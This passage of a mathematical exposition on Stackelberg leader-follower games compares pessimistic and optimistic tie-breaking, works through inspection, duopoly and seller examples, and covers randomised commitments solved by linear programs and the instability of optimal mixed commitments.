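2. x̄ minimises L(x, φ(x)) over all x in X.

The first condition requires the follower to play a best response after every commitment, including those the leader never makes. When there are several best responses, the follower may choose any of them under this definition. In the game with T and B, all four of the follower's possible rules satisfy the first condition.

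| Response to T | Response to B | Leader's cost from T | Leader's cost from B | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | R | 3 | 4 | T |
| Q | R | 2 | 4 | T |
| Q | Q | 2 | 1 | B |
| R | Q | 3 | 1 | B |

Each row is a subgame perfect equilibrium. In the first, the follower always breaks ties against the leader, as a pessimistic leader expects. In the third, it always breaks them in the leader's favor, as an optimistic leader expects. In the other two, it breaks ties in the leader's favor after one action and against the leader after the other.

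The leader's costs in these equilibria are 3, 2, 1 and 1. The cost is never 4, because a leader who expected the follower to answer B with R would play T instead. Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan prove a general version of this in *Lower Stackelberg equilibria* (2024). If the action sets are compact (closed and bounded) and the costs are continuous, a pair (x̄, ȳ) is the outcome of some subgame perfect equilibrium exactly when ȳ is a best response to x̄ and L(x̄, ȳ) ≤ J\*. The same holds in every finite game.

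To prove this, first consider an equilibrium. The leader's cost is no higher than L(x, φ(x)) for any other x, which is in turn no higher than the worst cost W(x). The leader's cost is therefore at most J\*, the smallest of the worst costs. For the converse, suppose a pair (x̄, ȳ) satisfies both conditions, and let the follower respond to x̄ with ȳ and to every other x with whichever best response is worst for the leader. Any deviation then costs the leader W(x), which is at least J\*, so the leader has no reason to deviate.

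Besides being the lowest worst-case cost the leader can secure, J\* is therefore an upper bound on the leader's cost in every subgame perfect equilibrium. This bound relies on the leader predicting φ correctly. If an optimistic leader plays B and the follower responds with R, the leader incurs a cost of 4, but the players are not in equilibrium because the leader's prediction was wrong.

There can be infinitely many equilibrium outcomes. In another example from the same paper, the leader chooses x from [0, 2] and the follower chooses y from [−1, 1], with L(x, y) = −x − y. The follower is indifferent when x is at most 1, and its only best response is −1 when x is above 1. An optimistic leader chooses x = 1 and hopes for y = 1, which would give it a cost of −2, but its cost could be as high as 0. A pessimistic leader chooses x = 2 and secures a cost of −1. The equilibrium outcomes include every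 pair with x between 0 and 1 and y at least 1 − x, and the leader's cost in them takes every value from −2 to −1.

### When no commitment achieves the minimum

Unlike in a finite game, the pessimistic minimum may not exist when the leader chooses from a continuous range. Caruso and colleagues show this with L(x, y) = −x + y and F(x, y) = −xy, where both players choose from [−1, 1].

If x is negative, −xy increases with y, so the follower chooses y = −1. If x is positive, it chooses y = 1. If x is 0, its cost is 0 whatever it does, and every y is a best response. The leader's worst cost is therefore

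W(x) = −x − 1 if x < 0, and W(x) = −x + 1 if x ≥ 0

| Leader's commitment x | Follower's best responses | Leader's worst cost |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| −0.1 | −1 | −0.9 |
| −0.01 | −1 | −0.99 |
| 0 | Everything from −1 to 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The leader's cost approaches −1 as x rises towards 0. At 0, the follower no longer has a reason to choose −1, and the leader risks a cost of 1. No commitment has a worst cost of −1, and for every commitment just below 0, one closer to 0 is better.

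The remedy is to define J\* as the greatest lower bound of the worst costs instead of their minimum, which makes it −1 here, and to accept an almost optimal commitment. For any small ε > 0, the leader can secure −1 + ε by choosing x = −ε. For example, x = −0.01 secures −0.99. The leader can therefore secure a cost as close to J\* as it likes, but nothing lower, and unlike in the finite case it may be unable to secure J\* itself.

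Choosing x very close to 0 is risky for the leader. At x = −0.01 the follower prefers −1 to 1 by only 0.02, so a follower that is slightly careless about its own costs might choose 1 and leave the leader with a cost of 1.01.

The same thing happens in the duopoly if the follower must pay a fixed cost of 16 before it can produce anything. If the leader produces 16 units, the follower can earn 16 by producing 4 units, which just covers the fixed cost, so it is indifferent between entering and staying out. The leader earns 64 if the follower enters and 128, at a margin of 8, if it stays out. Any output above 16 keeps the follower out, and the leader then wants to produce as little above 16 as possible. There is no smallest number above 16, so the pessimistic leader has no best output, but it can earn about 127.92, almost the full 128, by producing 16.01.

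The optimistic version has a solution in both examples. In the first, the leader chooses x = 0 and expects y = −1. In the second, it produces 16 and expects the follower to stay out. Caruso and colleagues state that an optimistic solution exists whenever X and Y are compact and L and F are continuous.

The optimistic leader's cost has a minimum because the set of pairs the leader chooses from is closed and bounded, and a continuous function always has a minimum on such a set. To see that the set is closed, take a sequence of pairs (xₙ, yₙ) that approaches (x, y), where each yₙ is a best response to xₙ. For any alternative z, F(xₙ, yₙ) ≤ F(xₙ, z). Since F is continuous, F(x, y) ≤ F(x, z), so y is a best response to x.

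This argument is not enough for the pessimistic leader, because M(x) may contain actions far from any best response to nearby commitments, as well as the limits of those responses. At x = 0, the action y = 1 becomes a best response, and the worst cost jumps from nearly −1 to 1. If the follower always has a single best response, this cannot happen, and a solution exists under the same conditions. The duopoly without a fixed cost is an example, since the leader can restrict itself to outputs between 0 and 24.

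In the first example, a subgame perfect equilibrium exists only if the follower responds to x = 0 with y = −1, the favourable response that an optimistic leader hopes for. If the follower responded with anything else, the leader would do better just below 0, and better still a little closer to 0, so its cost would have no minimum and there would be no equilibrium. The only subgame perfect outcome is therefore x = 0 with y = −1.

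This is not a good reason to assume optimism, because the follower has no motive to choose the response that the equilibrium needs. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* similarly notes that an optimistic equilibrium always exists in its games, but that this does not justify assuming that ties break in the leader's favour. In the example, the leader can avoid relying on the follower by choosing x = −0.01, which gives it almost the same cost.

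Researchers have used approximate solutions since at least 1985, when the working paper *Sequential Stackelberg E-Equilibria in Two-Person Games* proved that equilibria with a tolerance ε exist in a class of multi-stage games. Caruso and colleagues describe methods for choosing an almost optimal commitment that also withstands the follower's near-best responses.

### Small changes in the follower's costs

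Ties can also make J\* jump when the follower's costs change very slightly. Let both players choose from [−1, 1], with L(x, y) = x + y. If F = 0, the follower is always indifferent, so the leader's worst cost is x + 1 and J\* = 0 at x = −1. If F = y/n, the follower strictly prefers y = −1 however large n is, so the leader's worst cost is x − 1 and J\* = −2. (In the version that Caruso and colleagues give, L also rises by 1/n, so J\* is −2 + 1/n.) As n grows, F = y/n approaches 0, but J\* stays near −2.

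The leader chooses x = −1 in both games. What changes is the cost it can be sure of.

The altered inspection game shows the direction of the jumps. The table varies only the follower's cost of cheating when there is no inspection.

| Follower's cost of undetected cheating | J\* | Optimistic value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.01 | 1 | 1 |

If undetected cheating makes the follower worse off by 0.01, the follower complies without an inspection and the leader's cost is zero. If it makes the follower better off by 0.01, the leader has to inspect. When the follower is exactly indifferent, J\* equals whichever of the two neighbouring values is worse for the leader, and the optimistic value equals the other.

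Caruso and colleagues' 2024 paper gives a general result that holds under mild conditions. If the costs of a sequence of games approach those of a given game, the limit of their J\* values cannot exceed that game's J\*, and the limit of their optimistic values cannot fall below its optimistic value. This is because a tiny change in F can remove members from M(x) by breaking a tie, but it cannot turn a clearly inferior response into a best one. Removing members can never raise the leader's highest cost over M(x) or lower the lowest.

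This favours the pessimistic version for a leader that has estimated the follower's costs and found a tie. If the estimate is very slightly wrong, the leader's pessimistic Stackelberg strategy still secures a cost close to J\*, while an optimistic leader may incur a far higher cost than it expected. The pessimistic version does not protect a leader that misses a tie. For example, a leader that believes F = y/1000 when the follower is in fact indifferent will compute a cost of −2 and may incur 0.

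Exact ties are rare if the follower's costs are arbitrary numbers. Bulinski and colleagues prove that, for almost all follower payoffs in a finite game, each pure action of the leader has exactly one best response. Costs in real models are often less arbitrary, since they may be rounded, or zero for every action that makes no difference to the follower. Ties can also occur when the leader has a continuous range of actions, at points where the follower's best response switches, as at x = 0 above.

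Subgame perfect outcomes are more stable under small changes to the game. Caruso and colleagues show in the same paper that if subgame perfect outcomes of a sequence of games converge, and the costs converge too, the limit is a subgame perfect outcome of the limiting game. For example, the pair (−1, −1) is the outcome for every F = y/n, and it is one of the subgame perfect outcomes for F = 0.

This matters for computer methods that remove ties by altering F slightly. A common one adds a small multiple of y² to the follower's cost. When F = 0 and L = x + y, the follower then chooses y = 0, and the leader chooses x = −1, for a cost of −1. This outcome is subgame perfect, and its cost is halfway between the optimistic value of −2 and J\* = 0, but the follower chooses y = 0 only because of the added term. A related technique adds a small cost for moving away from the follower's previous action,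 which a real follower might care about.

### Several followers

With several followers, M(x) becomes the set of Nash equilibria among the followers when the leader plays x, and the pessimistic leader judges each x by the equilibrium that is worst for the leader.

*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* gives an example with one leader and two followers, each of whom chooses 0 or 1. The leader's cost equals the followers' combined gain. Everyone's cost is 0 if the followers make different choices, and otherwise the costs depend on the leader's action.

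| Leader's action | Followers' equilibrium | Cost to each follower | Leader's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both choose 0 | −2 | 4 |
| 0 | Both choose 1 | −3 | 6 |
| 1 | Both choose 0 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | Both choose 1 | −100 | 200 |

An optimistic leader chooses 1 and expects a cost of 2. A pessimistic leader chooses 0 and has a cost of at most 6. The optimistic leader's expectation is poorly justified, because both followers would rather have 100 each than 1 each. If they settle on the equilibrium they prefer, the leader's cost is 200.

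The optimistic assumption is much harder to justify with several followers than with one. A single follower is indifferent between its best responses, so it loses nothing by favouring the leader. Several followers usually prefer some of their equilibria to others, and the one that suits the leader may be bad for all of them. In this example, the pessimistic assumption is also the natural prediction.

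The worst case over equilibria requires more of the followers than J\* requires of one. A single follower only has to minimise its own cost, but each of several followers must also correctly anticipate what the others will do. Two followers that misjudge each other can end up outside every equilibrium. In the example this would help the leader, whose cost would be 0, but in other games the leader's cost could be higher than in the worst equilibrium.

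Sometimes the leader must also meet a requirement that depends on the followers' choices. Under the pessimistic rule in *Are Single-Leader-Multi-Follower Problems Particular Cases of Bilevel Optimization?* (2026), the requirement must hold at every equilibrium among the followers. For instance, a town that must keep a river's pollution below a legal limit could adopt a policy only if pollution stayed below the limit at every equilibrium among the chemical plants along the river.

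The pessimistic version is also harder to compute with several followers. *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi, 2018) studies a leader that can commit to probabilities and followers that respond with a pure Nash equilibrium. In the optimistic version, a computer can go through every combination of the followers' actions and solve a linear optimisation problem to find the commitment that minimises the leader's cost while making that combination an equilibrium. The time this takes grows polynomially with the size of the game.

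In the pessimistic version, the leader must also make sure that no worse combination is an equilibrium. It rules one out by giving at least one follower a reason to deviate, and it may have to choose that follower for a great many combinations at once. Coniglio and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard with two followers, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP. With three or more, even a rough approximation cannot be computed quickly unless P = NP. With a single follower, both versions can be solved quickly.

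They also find that, as with one follower, the pessimistic minimum may not exist. Their algorithm then returns a commitment whose guarantee is within any chosen distance of the best one. They do not claim that real followers would pick the best or the worst equilibrium for the leader. The two values give the narrowest range sure to contain the leader's cost when nobody knows which equilibrium the followers will reach.

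## Commitment to a randomised strategy

If the inspector must commit to a single action, its best choice is to inspect every time, at a cost of 1. Real inspectors rarely do this. A tax office, for example, audits only a fraction of returns, and the chance of an audit keeps many other taxpayers honest. In the model, a leader makes a randomised commitment by announcing a probability for each of its actions, but the follower does not see which action is drawn.

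The definitions of M(x) and J\* stay the same, except that x is now a list of probabilities instead of a single action. There are infinitely many such lists, so the leader may be able to approach J\* without reaching it, as with a continuous range of actions.

### The inspection game with probabilities

Let x be the probability that the leader inspects. As in the simultaneous game, the follower's average cost is 0 if it complies and 10x − 1 if it cheats, so the follower cheats when x is below 1/10, complies when x is above 1/10 and is indifferent when x is exactly 1/10. The leader's average cost is x if the follower complies and 10 − 4x if it cheats.

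| Inspection probability x | Follower's cost of cheating | Follower's response | Leader's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | Cheat | 10 |
| 0.05 | −0.5 | Cheat | 9.8 |
| 0.09 | −0.1 | Cheat | 9.64 |
| 0.1 | 0 | Either | 0.1 or 9.6 |
| 0.11 | 0.1 | Comply | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1 | Comply | 0.2 |
| 1 | 9 | Comply | 1 |

As x rises to 1/10, the leader's cost falls slowly from 10 towards 9.6. Just above 1/10 it drops to slightly more than 0.1, then rises again. The Stackelberg cost J\* is therefore 0.1, which is a tenth of its value without randomising and below the Nash cost of 2.

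The leader cannot secure a cost of exactly 0.1, because at x = 1/10 cheating is also a best response and would give the leader a cost of 9.6. Committing to x = 0.11 secures a cost of 0.11, and committing to x = 0.101 secures 0.101. For every commitment above 1/10, a slightly smaller one that is still above 1/10 secures a lower cost.

Randomising helps because a follower that cheats loses nine times as much when caught as it gains when not caught. Inspecting at random one time in ten is therefore enough to remove the incentive to cheat, and the leader saves the cost of the other nine inspections.

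The saving depends on the follower not seeing the draw. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, distinguishes committing to a probability distribution from drawing an action at random and then committing to it. Suppose the inspector drew its action first and announced the result. The follower would comply if an inspection was announced and cheat otherwise, so the leader's average cost would be x + 10(1 − x) = 10 − 9x. This is lowest at x = 1, where it equals 1, so the leader would gain nothing by randomising.

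Randomising also breaks the follower's tie between cheating and complying in the altered inspection game, where undetected cheating gains it nothing. If the leader inspects with probability x, cheating costs the follower 9x, so it prefers to comply whenever x is above zero. A leader that commits to inspecting with probability 0.001 guarantees itself a cost of 0.001, while a leader limited to single actions can guarantee only a cost of 1.

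### Best-response regions

The inspection game has two best-response regions. Cheating is a best response for the follower for every x from 0 to 1/10, and complying is a best response for every x from 1/10 to 1. Both are best responses at x = 1/10.

The best-response region of a follower action j is the set of all randomised commitments to which j is a best response. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) uses the same term and defines a separate set of regions for each possible type of follower.

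The follower's average cost for each action is a weighted sum of the leader's probabilities, so the condition that action j costs the follower no more than action k is a linear inequality. The region for j is the set of commitments that satisfy this inequality for every k. It therefore has flat sides and a finite number of corners, and it contains every mixture of any two commitments in it. Every commitment has at least one best response, so the regions together cover all the leader's commitments.

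The three-by-three game is an example of this in which the leader has more than two actions. These are the costs again, with the leader's cost first in each cell.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0, 2 | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |
| **Row 2** | 2, 0 | 3, 0 | 9, 5 |
| **Row 3** | 5, 1 | 6, 4 | 1, 2 |

Let a, b and c be the probabilities of rows 1, 2 and 3. The follower's average cost is 2a + c in column 1, a + 4c in column 2 and 3a + 5b + 2c in column 3. Column 3 costs the follower more than column 1 in every row, so it is never a best response. The follower weakly prefers column 1 to column 2 when 2a + c ≤ a + 4c, which simplifies to a ≤ 3c.

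The leader's possible commitments form a triangle with one row at each corner. The line a = 3c runs from the row 2 corner to the point on the opposite side where the leader plays row 1 with probability 3/4 and row 3 with probability 1/4. The follower's best response is column 1 on the row 3 side of this line and column 2 on the row 1 side.

### One linear program for each response

Within a region, the leader knows how the follower will respond (apart from ties at the edges), and its own average cost is also a weighted sum of its probabilities. Finding the lowest cost in the region is therefore a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities. Computers solve even large linear programs quickly. In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm used this to compute the best randomised commitment by solving one linear program for each follower action and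 keeping the best result.

Suppose the leader has m actions and plays action i with probability xᵢ. For a follower action j, the program in terms of costs is:

Minimise x₁L(1, j) + … + xₘL(m, j), subject to

- x₁F(1, j) + … + xₘF(m, j) ≤ x₁F(1, k) + … + xₘF(m, k) for every follower action k
- x₁ + … + xₘ = 1
- xᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

The first set of constraints ensures that j is a best response, and the others ensure that the xᵢ form a probability distribution. If no commitment makes j a best response, the program for j has no solution and the leader discards it. At least one of the programs always has a solution.

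For the inspection game, the two programs are short enough to solve by hand:

- **Comply:** minimise x subject to 0 ≤ 10x − 1. The constraint requires x to be at least 1/10, so the minimum is 0.1.
- **Cheat:** minimise 10 − 4x subject to 10x − 1 ≤ 0. The constraint requires x to be at most 1/10, so the minimum is 9.6.

The better result is 0.1, at x = 1/10.

A weighted sum always reaches its minimum at a corner of the region, although other points may do equally well. In the three-by-three game, the leader can therefore compare its costs at the corners of the two regions.

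| Commitment | Leader's cost if column 1 is the response | Leader's cost if column 2 is the response |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Not a best response | 4 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Row 3 | 5 | Not a best response |
| Row 1 with probability 3/4, row 3 with probability 1/4 | 1.25 | 4.5 |

The lowest entry is 1.25. The leader gets it by mixing rows 1 and 3, although playing either row alone is worse for the leader than playing row 2. In row 1 the leader would have a cost of 0 if the follower chose column 1, but the follower prefers column 2 by 1. In row 3 the follower prefers column 1 by 3. Playing row 3 with probability 1/4 and row 1 otherwise therefore makes the follower indifferent between the columns.

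If the leader puts slightly more weight on row 3, the follower strictly prefers column 1. For example, if the leader plays row 1 with probability 0.74 and row 3 with probability 0.26, the follower's costs are 1.74 in column 1 and 1.78 in column 2, and the leader secures a cost of 1.30. Randomising lowers J\* in this game from 3 to 1.25.

The programs give the optimistic value, because each one assumes that the follower plays j even when it is indifferent between j and another action. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* notes that an optimal commitment is guaranteed to exist only because ties are broken in the leader's favour. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) uses the same value as a benchmark for a leader facing a learning algorithm. It adds that this tie-breaking rule is a convention and doesn't imply that any particular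 algorithm would break ties this way.

The method is much faster than trying commitments one by one. Conitzer gives a formula for the number of commitments in which every probability is a multiple of 1/N. For a leader with ten actions and probabilities in whole percentages, this number is about 4.3 trillion, and the best of these commitments may still not be optimal. If the follower also has ten actions, the exact method needs ten linear programs with ten unknowns each.

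### Merging the programs

Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, showed that the separate programs can be merged into one. The unknowns are now the probabilities xᵢⱼ of each pair of actions (i, j). The program minimises the leader's average cost over all pairs, subject to one constraint for every two follower actions j and k:

x₁ⱼF(1, j) + … + xₘⱼF(m, j) ≤ x₁ⱼF(1, k) + … + xₘⱼF(m, k)

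This program also describes a more elaborate commitment, in which the leader draws a pair (i, j) at random, privately recommends action j to the follower, and plays i. The constraints ensure that the follower never gains by ignoring the recommendation.

With a single follower, the leader gains nothing by recommending actions. If it sometimes recommends j and sometimes k, its average cost after one of these recommendations is no higher than after the other. It can therefore always make that recommendation and play the strategy that went with it. The constraints for j and k are separate, so the follower still has no reason to deviate. The leader is then making an ordinary randomised commitment, so the merged program has the same value as the separate ones.

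Conitzer and Korzhyk timed both methods on randomly generated games with 50 actions per player. The merged program was usually much faster, except on a class of random zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. In their early tests, the merged program also seemed to scale less well to larger games, probably because it needs more memory.

With two or more followers, recommendations can help the leader. In an example by Conitzer and Korzhyk, the manager of a wildlife refuge goes to one of two open places, A or B. A lion can go to A or B or hide, and only wants to avoid people. A photographer can go to A or B to look for the lion, but would rather stay at home than go out and miss it. The manager's cost is −2 if it meets the lion, −1 if the lion is in the other place, and 0 if the lion hides.

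Without recommendations, a manager that randomises between A and B makes the lion hide, since the manager might be at either place. If the manager always goes to A, the lion can safely go to B, but if the lion goes there more than half the time, the photographer will go there too. The manager's cost is −1/2 at best. With recommendations, the manager tosses a coin to choose its own place, sends the lion to the other one, and tells the photographer to stay at home. The lion is always in the open and never meets anyone, the photographer does not know where the lion is, and the manager's cost is −1.

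### Committing to a dominated action

A leader may want to commit to a dominated action, which is one that is worse for it than another action whatever the follower does. A player in a simultaneous game would never use such an action. Conitzer illustrates the advantage of commitment with such a game. The game can describe a seller that chooses the quality of a service and a customer that decides whether to buy it, a situation Turocy and von Stengel also use in their introduction to game theory. The costs are negative because both players can profit.

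| | Customer stays away | Customer buys |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller offers low quality** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Seller offers high quality** | 0, 0 | −2, −1 |

High quality costs the seller 1 more than low quality whether or not the customer buys, so low quality dominates. The customer wants to buy if the quality is high and stay away if it is low. If the two choose simultaneously, the seller offers low quality, the customer expects this and stays away, and the seller's cost is −1.

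If the seller can commit to high quality, the customer buys and the seller's cost falls to −2. The seller can do better by committing to high quality with probability h. The customer's cost is −h if it buys and −(1 − h) if it does not, so it buys when h is above 1/2. The seller's cost is then −3(1 − h) − 2h = −3 + h, which approaches −2.5 as h falls towards 1/2. At h = 0.51, the seller's cost is −2.49.

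High quality raises the seller's costs, but it also leads the customer to buy, which is worth 2 to the seller. A customer who couldn't see the commitment wouldn't buy, whatever the seller intended.

### Tipping an indifferent follower

In all three games, the leader approaches the optimistic value by moving slightly away from the point where the follower is indifferent. The argument is general. Suppose the leader wants to commit to x, to which j is one of several best responses, and j is the only best response to some other commitment z. If the leader instead commits to the mixture (1 − ε)x + εz, for small ε > 0, the follower strictly prefers j, because j is at least as good as any other action under x and strictly better under z. The leader's cost changes by ε(L(z, j) − L(x, j)), which the leader can make as small as it likes by choosing ε.

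In the inspection game, j is complying, x is inspecting with probability 0.1 and z is always inspecting. With ε = 1/90, the mixture gives an inspection probability of 0.11, and the leader's cost is 0.01 higher than at the tie.

Applied work often relies on this argument to justify the optimistic version. In *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection*, MacQueen, Bombardieri and colleagues (2020) study a company that can run only a few detection tools at once and so randomises over sets of tools, while an attacker chooses which software vulnerability to exploit. They write that a leader can always change its probabilities very slightly to make the follower strictly prefer one of its best responses, and they therefore regard favourable tie-breaking as essentially harmless.

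The argument needs the commitment z, which does not always exist. A follower action is inducible if it is the only best response to some commitment of the leader, and not every best response is inducible. The leader can test an action j with one more linear program, which finds the commitment where the follower's cost for j is furthest below its cost for the best other action. If that margin is positive, j is inducible.

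Tipping can fail when the inspected party has an additional option. Suppose it can also pay a settlement that leaves it with half the gain or loss it would get from cheating, and that brings the leader 3 with or without an inspection.

| | Follower complies | Follower cheats | Follower settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader does not inspect** | 0, 0 | 10, −1 | −3, −0.5 |
| **Leader inspects** | 1, 0 | 6, 9 | −3, 4.5 |

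The follower's cost of settling is 5x − 0.5, half its cost of cheating. When x is below 1/10, both costs are negative, so the follower prefers cheating, which has the lower cost. When x is above 1/10, both are positive, so it prefers complying, which costs 0. Settling is a best response only at x = 1/10, where all three options cost the follower 0.

An optimistic leader commits to inspecting with probability 1/10 and expects a cost of −3. A small change to this commitment can't secure that cost, because the follower then stops settling altogether. A leader that wants a guarantee still has to inspect slightly more than one time in ten, so J\* remains 0.1.

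Responses can also fail to be inducible because the leader's actions affect them in the same way. If a guard's route always includes two neighbouring entrances, the guard covers both or neither. An attacker that values them equally will be indifferent between them whatever the guard does, even if the owner cares far more about one than the other. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018) studies problems of this kind, in which a defender protects a set of targets. The defender can change its strategy slightly to narrow down the targets that the attacker finds equally attractive, but only to certain inducible groups. Its guarantee depends on the worst target for it in such a group.

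### The range of equilibrium costs

The inducible responses determine J\*. Two follower actions are duplicates if they always cost the follower the same. If there are no duplicates, J\* is the leader's lowest cost over the regions of the inducible responses. The optimistic value is the leader's lowest cost over all the regions, whether or not the response is inducible.

The proof bounds J\* from above and then from below. The leader can get as close as it likes to the best point in an inducible response's region by tipping, so J\* is no higher than the smallest of the costs at these points. J\* is also no lower. The region of a response that is not inducible contains no commitment together with all its neighbours, as with the single point x = 1/10 for settling. Finitely many such regions cannot fill any part of the space of commitments, so the regions of the inducible responses cover all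 of it. Every commitment therefore has at least one inducible best response, and the leader's worst cost at that commitment is at least its cost under that response. If the follower has duplicate actions, the leader treats them as one response and counts the worst of them.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, showed that the leader's equilibrium payoffs form an interval, which in terms of costs runs from the optimistic value to J\*. Both ends follow from the earlier result that a best response can be the outcome of a subgame perfect equilibrium exactly when it costs the leader at most J\*. At the optimistic leader's commitment, the leader's cost is the optimistic value under the follower's most favourable best response and at least J\* under its worst. Since the follower is indifferent between these responses, it can mix them to produce any cost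 in between.

In the game with settlements, the interval runs from −3 to 0.1. At x = 1/10 the follower can settle, comply or mix the two, and in each case the leader has no reason to change its commitment. In the game with T and B, where the follower is always indifferent between Q and R, the interval runs from 1 to 3. The original inspection game has only one equilibrium cost, 0.1, where the leader inspects one time in ten and the follower always complies. If the follower sometimes cheated at that inspection rate, the leader would do better to inspect slightly more often.

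Von Stengel and Zamir also showed that the interval is a single point for generic games, which roughly means that the two ends differ only if the costs satisfy some exact equality. They differ in the settlement example because the follower's cost of settling is exactly half its cost of cheating. If the follower gained 0.51 instead of 0.5 from settling without an inspection, settling would be its only best response at inspection rates between about 0.098 and 0.102. The leader could then secure −3, so both values would be −3. If the follower gained 0.49, it would never settle, and both values would be 0.1.

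Their later paper, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010), extends the analysis to every finite two-player game, including those with coincidences. According to the paper, most of its conclusions fail with three or more players.

### Why the best randomised commitment is fragile

The result for generic games is a good argument that the optimistic version does not overstate what a leader can achieve, but it does not show that the leader can safely play the commitment that is optimal in that version. In the inspection game, both values are 0.1, yet a leader that commits to exactly 1/10 may have a cost of 9.6.

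Bulinski and colleagues proved in June 2026 that this is the normal situation. They call a commitment that is optimal in the optimistic version unstable if the follower has another best response to it that costs the leader more. The difference between the leader's costs at the worst and the most favourable of the best responses is the gap. For almost all finite games, they show, there is only one optimal commitment, and one of two things is true:

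- It is a single action, and the follower has a unique best response to it.
- It is randomised, and it is unstable.

"Almost all" means that the statement would hold with probability one if every cost in the table were drawn at random from a continuous range. The inspection game illustrates the second case, with a gap of 9.6 − 0.1 = 9.5. The other two games in which the leader gains by randomising are also unstable.

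| Game | Best optimistic commitment | Leader's cost if the tie goes its way | Leader's cost if it does not | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Inspect with probability 1/10 | 0.1 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| Three-by-three | Row 1 with probability 3/4, row 3 with probability 1/4 | 1.25 | 4.5 | 3.25 |
| Seller and customer | High quality with probability 1/2 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

If the leader has only one best commitment and it is randomised, the follower has at least two best responses to it. If the follower had only one, j, the commitment would lie inside the region where j is the best response. The leader could then shift a little probability from one of the actions it uses to another, or the same amount the other way, and j would still be the best response. The leader's cost changes at a constant rate along this line. If it falls in one direction, the commitment was not the best, and if it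 does not change, the commitment was not the only best one. Both cases contradict the assumption.

We still need to show that these responses cost the leader different amounts. The follower's costs alone determine the regions and their finitely many corners. Once these are fixed, the leader's costs at two different responses are averages of different random numbers, and they are equal with probability zero.

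The gap is usually not negligible. If the leader's costs are drawn uniformly from the range −W to W, the probability that the best commitment is randomised and has a gap of at most Δ is at most a constant times Δ/W. The constant depends only on the number of actions, but it grows with the number of corners, so the bound may be weak for large games.

The proof does not change the follower's costs, so the first part of the theorem also covers followers whose costs have many ties. With such a follower, committing to a single action can be unstable too. In the altered inspection game, the optimistic leader never inspects, and the gap is 10. Slightly changing the follower's costs would remove this tie, but slightly changing the leader's would not.

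Ties are common for a follower that cares only whether its result is good enough. Bulinski and colleagues examined a conjecture that an optimistic leader never does worse against such a follower than against one that minimises its cost exactly. They proved it for games in which the best commitment against the exact minimiser is a single action, and found counterexamples among the remaining games. The following costs fit the pattern of one of their counterexamples.

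| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0, −1 | −4, 0 |
| **Row 2** | −1, −1 | −2, −2 |

Against a follower that exactly minimises its expected cost, the leader mixes the two rows equally. Column 2 then costs the follower −1 on average, the same as column 1, and an optimistic leader expects a cost of −3. Suppose instead that the follower is satisfied with any cost of −1 or less. Column 1 always satisfies it, but column 2 does so only in row 2, so the follower chooses column 1 if there is any chance of row 1. The leader's best commitment is then row 2, where it hopes for a cost of −2. The follower does not value a cost below −1, so its lower cost in row 2, column 2 cannot make up for the risk of row 1.

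*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016) connects stable single-action commitments with Nash equilibrium. If the leader's best commitment is a single action and the follower has a unique best response j to it, the follower still plays j after the leader moves a little probability to another action. If that other action had a lower cost for the leader against j, the original commitment would not have been the best. So the leader's action is also its best response to j, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. A game without a pure Nash equilibrium, such as the inspection game, will therefore almost always have a best commitment that is randomised, and so unstable.

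Zero-sum games are an exception to the theorem. In rock-paper-scissors, the best commitment is to play each action with probability 1/3, and all three responses are then equally good for the follower. The leader's expected cost is the same whichever response the follower chooses, because in a zero-sum game responses with equal cost to the follower also have equal cost to the leader. Zero-sum games make up a negligible share of all games, since each pair of costs must be exact opposites, but they make up a large share of the games people play for fun.

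Bulinski and colleagues conclude that leaders should be sceptical of optimistic solutions that depend on randomising, and should choose their commitments by pessimistic or robust criteria instead. A leader can follow this advice and still randomise. The inspector's commitment to inspect with probability 0.11 is randomised, and the follower's only best response is to comply. However, the follower prefers complying by 0.1, so the commitment is safe only if the follower notices differences that small. Each further percentage point of inspection leaves the leader 0.01 worse off and adds 0.1 to the follower's loss from cheating.

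## The Stackelberg cost compared with simultaneous play and the security level

Committing to inspect slightly more than one time in ten lowers an inspector's cost from an average of 2 in simultaneous play to just above 0.1. A leader facing one follower usually gains from commitment or at least loses nothing, but this depends on how the follower breaks ties and whether the leader can randomise.

### J\* and the security level

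J\* is never higher than the security level. For any action x, W(x) is the leader's highest cost over M(x), and the leader's worst case against an unrestricted follower is its highest cost over all of Y. Since M(x) is a subset of Y, W(x) cannot exceed that worst case. This holds for every x, so the minimum of W(x), which is J\*, cannot exceed the minimum of the worst case, which is the security level. The same proof works if x is a list of probabilities.

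The leader's cost in a Nash equilibrium cannot exceed the security level either. The leader's equilibrium choice is a best response to the follower's choice, so its cost is no higher than that of the leader's most cautious choice against the same follower choice. The most cautious choice never gives a cost above the security level.

The inspection game has four different figures for the leader.

| Figure | What the leader relies on | Leader's choice | Leader's cost |
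|---|---|---|---|
| Security level | Nothing | Always inspect | 6 |
| Nash cost | The follower cheats exactly 1/5 of the time | Inspect with probability 1/10 | 2 |
| J\* without randomising | The follower sees the action and is rational | Always inspect | 1 |
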